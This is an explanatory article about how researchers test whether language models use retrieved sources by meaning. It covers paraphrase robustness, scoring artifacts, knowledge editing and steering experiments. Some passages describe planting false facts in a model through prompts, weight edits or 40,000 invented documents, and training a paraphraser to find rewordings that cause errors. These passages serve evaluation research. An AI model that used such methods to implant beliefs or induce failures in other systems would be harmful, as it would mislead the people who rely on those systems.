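Nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered the questions with retrieved passages. On average, the harder wording reduced the number of correct answers by 14.5% to 18.2%, depending on the question set. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 41% correct counts as 18%. On the PopQA question set, the loss was 22.4% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 16.3% for one with 72 billion. Larger models may be better at reading difficult questions, but the passages also changed with the wording, so reading difficulty accounts for only part of the loss.

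Perçin and colleagues isolated the reading step by supplying only correct documents. They padded the Cannes question with a long description of the festival and its guests. Such padding made little difference on two general question sets but caused large drops on biomedical questions.

A model that fails on convoluted language has a weakness, but it may still be able to connect different wordings of a simpler text. Testers can check this by rewriting the source to match the difficult question, for example as "Officials discontinued pedestrian access to the Orsel crossing on 4 May." If the model still fails, the language is probably too hard for it. If it answers correctly from this version but not from the original notice, it more likely has trouble connecting the two wordings.

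### The search program fetched a different document

If the system runs a new search for each wording, the model may never see the document that answers the reworded question. Cao and colleagues measured separately how much rewording worsened searching and answering, using four question sets and five kinds of rewording. For each kind, they rewrote 5,000 questions from each set. A search program chose five passages per question, and nine models answered from those passages.

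Averaging their results over the four question sets, for the search program ModernBERT, gives these relative losses:

| Change to the question | Searches that found the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | −6.1% | −6.8% |
| Less formal | −11.7% | −12.3% |
| Harder to read | −13.9% | −16.2% |
| Typing errors | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Translated into Afrikaans and back | −20.1% | −27.6% |

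Most kinds of rewording hurt search and answers about equally, so failed searches could account for most of the wrong answers. The averages can't prove this, because the questions that lost a useful passage may not be the ones that lost a correct answer. Translation hurt answers more than search, possibly because it sometimes damaged the question itself. For example, it turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", and the people who checked the questions accepted changes of up to two characters in a name.

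Other results also suggest that the search step can cause failures. On PopQA, rewording reduced correct answers by an average of 22.5% with retrieval, but by 10.8% when the models answered from parametric memory. The useful passages often ranked lower in the search results rather than disappearing. With Contriever, another search program, the loss from typing errors was 22.2% when it returned five passages and 12.0% when it returned 100.

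Cao and colleagues could have separated the two steps more cleanly by giving the models the same passages for both wordings. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and five paraphrases of each question. The model answered each paraphrase twice, first from the five documents retrieved for that paraphrase and then from the documents retrieved for the original question. The paper calculates document overlap the same way as word overlap between two texts, so if two searches return five documents each and share two, they have 2 of 8 distinct documents in common, an overlap of 25%.

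Another model judged how far the answers to different paraphrases gave the same information. Three of the six question sets had these results:

| Question set | Document overlap | Consistency with separate searches | Consistency with the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Keeping the original documents when a question was reworded removed about half of the inconsistency on TriviaQA and a quarter of it on HotpotQA, with the other four datasets in between. The rest must come from how the model responded to the question's wording, since the software always chose the most likely token, without random variation. But inconsistent answers aren't always wrong, especially when a question has several acceptable answers. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable when the questions were reworded,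 with or without the original documents.

The fixed document also has to contain the answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (2023) ran an early version of this experiment, giving a retrieval model called Atlas the same text for every wording of a question. Relevant text made its answers more consistent, while irrelevant text lowered consistency and accuracy. Perçin and colleagues found that typing errors greatly hurt performance when models answered from parametric memory, but the models mostly recovered when given correct documents, especially if only 10% of the words contained errors.

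A tester can therefore rerun each failed question with a short document known to contain the answer. If the model now answers correctly, the fault was probably in the search. A short document also makes the model less likely to overlook the relevant sentence, as many models did in the needle tests.

### The answer was right but the scorer rejected it

If the answer key lists "4 May", a scorer that requires an exact match will reject "The bridge shut on the fourth of May." Rewording a question can cause more of these scoring errors by changing how the model phrases its answer. When Cao and colleagues made questions more polite, the models gave longer replies. On the Natural Questions question set, exact matches fell by 44.6%, but replies containing the correct answer fell by only 4.7%.

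Searching the reply for the expected words can also miss correct answers. When questions from MS MARCO, a set of web searches, were made less formal, the largest Qwen model lost 20.7% of its correct answers by this measure but 4.1% when a model judged the replies. Judging by meaning doesn't always reduce the measured loss, however. On PopQA, the loss was 10.7% by word search and 11.8% by the model judge.

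Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models six sets of questions with 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored Google's Gemma-2-9B by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy on ARC's harder questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

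To check the judge, people scored one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each set, and they largely agreed with the judge. Overall, 73% of the questions were answered either correctly in every version or incorrectly in every version. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the instructions, and a stable average can hide that variation. Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions and the answer format, so their result doesn't show that models are equally stable when a source changes.

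A more lenient scorer can't always find an answer in a model's response. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five small models from 2025 on 150 requests, each with five rewordings. When the original prompt asked for only a label or a single choice, the reworded versions often produced conversational prose. Only about 22% of these responses contained the correct label, and about 78% contained none of the permitted answers. The type of task predicted this failure better than the choice of model did.

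A model can discuss a question sensibly without naming any of the permitted labels, so the 78% doesn't measure how often the model misunderstood. Rewording a prompt may also make the required format less clear, in which case the failure is partly due to the paraphrase. To avoid this, the tester can keep the format instruction identical in every version and reword only the question or the source.

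Some tests score a model by the probability it gives to a fixed wording of each option, so they can penalise a model that would word the same answer differently. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* reduces this problem by scoring each option on the most probable of several wordings. This raised the scores of correct and incorrect options by similar amounts, so it didn't favour the incorrect ones.

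If the tester has saved the model's answers, rescoring them takes little work and should come before any new experiment. If 6 of the 24 answers counted as lost after rewording in the 200-question test turn out to be correct but in a different form, retention rises from 86.7% to 90%. The tester also has to rescore the answers to the original wording, or the correction will favour the paraphrases.

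### The result depends on which paraphrases the tester chooses

Even when every paraphrase is accurate and the scoring is fair, a failure rate applies only to the kind of paraphrases tested. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a paraphrasing model to find rewordings that cause errors. In the first stage, it earned a reward for varying a question's wording while keeping its meaning. In the second, it earned a reward only when a model that had answered the original question correctly got the paraphrase wrong, with larger rewards for more serious errors.

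The failure rate measures how easily a targeted search can find a rewording that makes the models fail. It could be much lower on paraphrases that people ordinarily write. The models also answered from parametric memory, without a source, so their failures reflect unstable recall, not poor integration of retrieved information.

On the SimpleQuestions dataset, one such paraphrase made GPT-5 fail 9.9% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When a single error among five paraphrases counted as a failure, the rate rose to 26.0%. Taking the worst of several attempts raises almost any failure rate, but independent errors would have raised this one to about 41%, so GPT-5's errors were concentrated on certain questions.

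On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B failed 34.0% of the questions when an untrained paraphraser reworded them and 55.1% when the trained one did. A failure counted only if the rewording kept the question's meaning, as 64.7% of the untrained paraphraser's rewordings did and 87.5% of the trained one's. Dividing by these shares gives failure rates of roughly 53% and 63% per valid paraphrase, so about half of the gap came from the trained paraphraser producing more valid paraphrases. For two Qwen models, the same calculation reduces a gap of 15 points to about 4 or 5. These estimates are rough because the shares of valid paraphrases also include questions that the models originally got wrong.

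Some of the paraphrases counted as valid may not preserve the question's meaning. DeepSeek-V3 judged meaning in both training and testing, so the paraphraser could have learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. But the failures seem to reflect weaknesses that ordinary paraphrases also expose. After Yu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these difficult paraphrases, the share of SimpleQuestions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, even when the test paraphrases came from DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to write difficult ones.

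The choice of paraphraser can affect results even when nobody selects for errors. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had trained on particular books by asking them to pick the original passage when it was shown with three paraphrases. A model should do this better for a book it has seen. For Claude 2.1, the AUC for separating older books it had probably seen from newer ones was 0.948 when Claude 2.0 wrote the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT did.

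Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at recognising text it wrote itself. That is probably not the whole explanation, because recognising its own style should also have helped Claude with the newer books. DE-COP tests memory of exact wording, so a high score does not indicate integration, but its result shows that changing the paraphraser can change the same model's score.

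Cao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the PopQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B's performance fell by 13.0% with informal wording and 10.8% with polite wording. When Llama-3.1-70B rewrote a sample of 500, the order reversed, with losses of 11.9% for informal wording and 13.9% for polite wording. By contrast, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* repeated its main experiments with paraphrases from Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found the same pattern with all three, so its result is less likely to depend on one model's style. A tester can also use paraphrases from several models or from people and report each set of scores separately.

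## What evidence of integration goes beyond paraphrase?

Even a faultless paraphrase test only requires information that the source states. A model could pass it by linking the Orsel footbridge to "closed" and "4 May" and recognising many ways of asking about that link. Someone who understands the notice can also answer questions about things it doesn't mention. The visitor's question about crossing on 6 May is one example, and the table gives two more.

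| Question | Likely answer | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Will the café at the far end of the bridge get more customers on foot, or fewer? | Fewer | Walkers used the bridge to get there |
| Should a van driver who uses the road bridge change route? | No | Vans don't cross footbridges |

A model that merely associates "closed" with disruption would get the van question wrong. Such questions test whether the model combines the retrieved information with other knowledge. Because their answers are easy to guess, each question also needs a version of the notice that reverses its answer.

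### Facts written into the weights

Early research on knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model's parametric memory by altering its weights, showed that a model can handle rewordings of a fact without drawing its consequences. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method called ROME. It works on a feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. ROME treats one table of weights in this network as a memory that maps a vector identifying a subject (the key) to a vector carrying facts about that subject (the value). For example, ROME can change the value for the Space Needle so that the model places it in Paris instead of Seattle.

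1. It records the key *k* at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts.
2. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model complete a sentence about the tower's location with "Paris".
3. It changes the table *W* so that *k* now produces *v*, while disturbing other memories as little as possible.

The new table is

*W*new = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*

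Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so the method can avoid the most heavily used ones. Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*.

Meng and colleagues tested such edits with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with about two reworded prompts for each. They wanted to distinguish robust storage of a fact from "the superficial regurgitation of target words". After a ROME edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 96.4% of the reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J, compared with 24.7% and 18.6% before editing. This criterion is lenient, because the new answer needn't be the model's most probable one.

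Meng and colleagues noted that the edits worked in only one direction. The model stored "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both took two edits. After a similar edit to record that the Orsel footbridge had closed, a model might still fail to answer which crossing in Orsel was closed.

### What edited models missed

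In 2023, two groups tested what else changes when you edit a fact in a language model. Cohen, Biran and colleagues begin *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* with the example that if Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, he is also Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They used only successful edits, and only related facts that the model knew before the edit.

When a question used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for "Prince", accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy was much lower on questions about the new fact's consequences. For three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, average accuracy ranged from 26.5% to 39.1% on logical consequences and from 13.6% to 39.1% on questions that combined the new fact with another one. Most errors were refusals, wrong names or unrelated text rather than the old answer, so the edits had disturbed related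 knowledge without updating it correctly.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every separate fact in the chain for 84.6% of the test cases, but it answered the chained question correctly in only 7.4%. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly, so the task was already hard for it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its score after editing rose to 19.9%.

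A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore counts a chained question as solved only if the final answer and every intermediate answer are correct.

A more recent paper, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the edits fail. The researchers edited one fact in GPT-J and asked two-step questions, such as which country the world's tallest building is in. When they changed the first fact (which building is tallest) in layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of reworded questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the second fact, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it could answer questions about both, and errors on the two facts were independent, it would have answered about 84% of the two-step questions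 correctly.

When they changed the second fact (where the building stands) in the same layer, the two-step score was 3.9%. He and colleagues call one cause "hopping too late". The model has to identify the building before it can look up the country, and by then it may have passed the layer that holds the new fact. Writing the same fact into six layers raised the score to 39.8%, but the edited models often gave the new answer for unrelated subjects.

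These results are about old models and a particular way of storing facts. GPT-J dates from 2021, and He and colleagues had it answer without written reasoning.

### Why a source in the context is different

Editing a model puts the new fact in its weights, where it is available only when the right key reaches the right layer. A retrieved document stays in the model's input, where attention heads in every layer can access it. A model that fails on the consequences of an edited fact could therefore succeed when it is given the same fact in a document.

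Cohen and colleagues found signs of integration beyond paraphrase in 2023. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the model's weights. On average, this beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. GPT-3 scored 83.3% to 100% on questions that combined the new fact with something the model had learned in training about the same person or thing. It scored only 31.0% to 69.0% on logical consequences of the new fact, partly because it often declined to answer.

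The same difference appears in a larger model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, an editing method related to ROME, and further training on 40,000 invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. The tests avoided asking for the fact itself:

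- in a practical task, the model might write code for a smart oven;
- a question about consequences might concern heat safety in commercial bakeries;
- an estimate might require the maintenance budget of a bakery, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

The prompt and the invented documents both led the model to use most of the false facts in these tests, but the editing method did not. Since a prompt is the closest of the three to a retrieved source, this is good evidence that a 2024 model could already use information from its input in tasks several steps removed from it. However, the researchers' descriptions of each false fact included some of its implications, so the model may have read a few of the consequences instead of working them out.

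Slocum and colleagues then challenged both models, for example by telling them to answer from common sense or by having another model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. They conclude that the prompted model had never believed the fact. Belief is too strict a standard for a retrieved source, though, because a reader can work out everything a notice implies and still suspect that it is wrong.

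### Questions that need every sentence

In most of these tests, the model combines one new fact with something it already knows. *NEEDLECHAIN* (Moon and Lim, 2025) instead spreads the information across a text in which every sentence is needed to answer the question. One sentence gives a person's weekly pay, and each of the others relates two people's pay, as in "B earns twice as much as A". The model has to work out the pay of the last person in the chain.

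They presented the same sentences in the order needed for the calculation (forward), in reverse (backward) and shuffled (mixed). For comparison, they made texts in which every sentence states one person's pay directly, so the model needs only one sentence to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and number of sentences | Only one needed | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
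|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 88.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, 20 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50 | 99.5 | 80.5 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, 200 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The longest of these texts is only about 2,000 tokens, so the models could easily find a sentence, but they had trouble using all the sentences together. The order of the sentences doesn't change what they mean, so the gap between the forward and backward columns also shows that the models sometimes changed their answers after a kind of rewording. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones can probably follow longer chains.

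Some of the errors were in arithmetic. With 50 sentences, most wrong answers mentioned every person but reached the wrong amount. With more sentences, the models increasingly left people out. Letting a model write code raised its score from 5.0% to 73.0% on adding up 20 separately stated amounts. On forward chains of 50 sentences, code made almost no difference (76.5% without it and 74.0% with it), so weak arithmetic doesn't explain all the failures.

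NeedleChain tests whether a model can combine statements in the source. The text usually doesn't contain the answer, so the model can't copy it. But each name appears in the same form in both sentences that mention it, so a program can follow the chain by matching names and then doubling or halving. A high score would therefore show that a model can combine statements, but not that it can recognise the same fact in different words.

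A test can require both. Suppose the search returns the Orsel notice and a leaflet: "The spring walk takes place on 6 May. Its only way over the river is the crossing for pedestrians." The question is whether the walk can follow its planned route.

| Change to the two sources | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| The notice is in different words | No |
| The bridge closes on 14 May | Yes |
| The walk takes place on 2 May | Yes |
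| The walk uses the road bridge | Yes |
| The notice is missing | Yes, as far as the leaflet says |
| The leaflet is missing | Impossible to tell |

A model that simply answers no about old bridges fails the versions where the answer is yes, and a program that only compares the two dates fails the road-bridge version. Getting all seven versions right would be strong evidence that a model used the meaning of both documents. A tester would still need many such pairs, because the model could have learned a rule that happens to fit this one.

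### When the source conflicts with what the model expects

A model usually favors some answers before it reads a retrieved document. If it remembers from old tourist guides that the bridge is open all year, the notice competes with that memory. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this competition in more than ten million trials with twelve open-weight models. They recorded the probability a model gave to each possible answer, then showed it an answer that supposedly came from a tool or a user and measured the probabilities again.

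Their formula for the new probabilities is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + *a*) × exp *φ*(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before the evidence, and *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent 1 + *a*, the prior weight, measures how strongly the model's earlier probabilities influence the later ones. The term *φ* is the effect of the evidence, which the formula applies only to the proposed answer.

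Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 0.90 and "closed" 0.10 before it reads the Orsel notice, and the notice gives "closed" a push of 3. Updating by the ordinary rules of probability corresponds to a prior weight of 1, so the two answers score 0.90 and 0.10 × e³ = 2.01, and the probability of "closed" becomes 0.69. With a prior weight of 0.4, the scores are 0.90^0.4 = 0.96 and 0.10^0.4 × e³ = 8.00, and the probability becomes 0.89. A lower prior weight therefore gives more probability to an answer the model had rated unlikely, whether or not that answer is true.

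On arithmetic problems, all nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65, which means the models' earlier answers still had an influence. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65.4% of wrong answers that matched its own most common mistake, but only 6.4% of comparable wrong answers that it had never produced.

These measurements test whether the answer changes with the source, and they show degrees of influence that a right-or-wrong score misses. But the evidence was a proposed answer rather than a document, and a model can adopt a proposed answer by copying it. The formula is also an approximation. When Kawada and Kellis measured several answers at once, the proposed one received only 31% to 60% of the total push, because the evidence also affected the other answers.

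Another experiment shows more directly that adopting an answer differs from weighing it. Models had to assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list held. Checking a solution is easy because it only requires going through the list. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when its only task was to check them, but adopted every one when they appeared as suggestions while it was solving the problem. Each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions it had rejected.

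The models checked suggestions and solved problems in separate runs, so a model may not have checked a suggestion while solving. More written reasoning helped Gemma-4-31B, the one model that used much of it. On problems in physics and molecular biology, it adopted 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of its answers with the least reasoning and 21% in the third with the most. When it had to answer briefly, it adopted 93%. A test of integration should therefore allow reasoning and report how much the model used.

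### Information in the model that doesn't affect the answer

Researchers often look for integration by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from a model's internal activity. If a probe could tell whether the notice said the bridge was open or closed, the model would have encoded that difference, but it might still answer from memory.

Kawada and Kellis found a case of this kind. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137. A probe could distinguish wrong answers with the right last digit from other wrong answers in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with scores of 0.84 and 0.75, compared with about 0.47 for randomly shuffled labels. The researchers then steered each model by adding a vector to its internal activity as it ran, along the direction that separated the two kinds of answer. This raised Gemma's acceptance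 of wrong answers from 37% to 53% but left Llama's unchanged, although the probe had scored higher on Llama.

Kawada and Kellis distinguish information that a probe can decode from information that controls the decision. Semantic integration requires control, because the answer has to depend on what the source means. A failed steering experiment can't completely rule out control, since the model might use the same information in a form that the chosen direction misses. Kawada and Kellis reduced this worry by steering at layers throughout Llama, which had little effect at any of them.

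A model's own account of whether it relied on a source is also weak evidence. In 60 trials, Llama judged whether a proposed answer was correct, solved the problem, then judged the proposed answer again. Before solving, it called the answer correct 58 times. The researchers then altered its internal activity so that it never adopted the proposed answer, and afterwards it called that answer incorrect all 60 times. Its second judgement followed the answer it had just given.

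Steering can also change whether a model uses its source. Farahani and colleagues built pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer to a question. One question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica). One sentence in the pair said the ridge was in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers averaged the models' internal activity over thousands of sentences of each type and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector.

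Adding the vector made the models ignore a false but relevant sentence and recall the true answer. For Gemma2-2B, this worked on up to 66% of questions in one test set. It required a strength of 30, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and made the model's text less fluent. Subtracting the vector made the models copy an answer from an irrelevant sentence. A strength of 3 was enough at any of the three positions tested, with little loss of fluency.

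This is strong evidence that the vector affects whether the models copy, but a model that copies a word from an irrelevant sentence is not using the source's meaning. Without steering, the models tended to copy from relevant sentences and not from irrelevant ones, but they could have done this by matching words, without understanding them, because the relevant sentences repeated the subject and much of the wording of the question. The models were also small, with 1 or 2 billion parameters, and were prompted to copy the answer from the context if it was there.

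*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) studied larger models with real retrieved documents. Yeh and Li recorded the internal state at the last token of the prompt and compared states with and without a document. A random document changed the final-layer state a lot, while a relevant one barely changed it. In the last layers, the state with a relevant document moved back towards the state with no document. They conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm information already stored in a model's parameters, and that this parametric memory dominates the later layers.

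Yeh and Li's accuracy figures don't fit that conclusion well. When given a relevant document, Gemma3-27B correctly answered 65.2% of the TriviaQA questions it had failed without one. For those questions, a document that hardly moved the internal state often corrected the answer. Yeh and Li plotted each state in two dimensions, which keep only the largest differences between states, and the identity of the answer may lie in smaller ones.

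The largest difference may instead be between answering and declining to answer. With a random document, Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the questions it could answer alone and 98.1% of the others. A version of the model not trained to follow instructions declined far less often, and its internal state no longer shifted much when the document was random. If so, the size of the shift mostly indicates whether the model is about to refuse, and a small shift is no evidence that it ignored the document. Yeh and Li also looked at only one position, although a model can draw on the document when generating each token of its answer.

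A more direct experiment would use patching. A researcher could record the model's activity at the tokens of the Orsel notice when the closure date is 14 May, insert it into a run where the date is 4 May, and ask the model whether the spring walk can go ahead. If the answer changed from no to yes, the model's encoding of the notice would be controlling a conclusion that the notice doesn't state. The same patch should leave the answer at yes when the walk uses the road bridge. Otherwise, the patch may only be making a particular word more likely.
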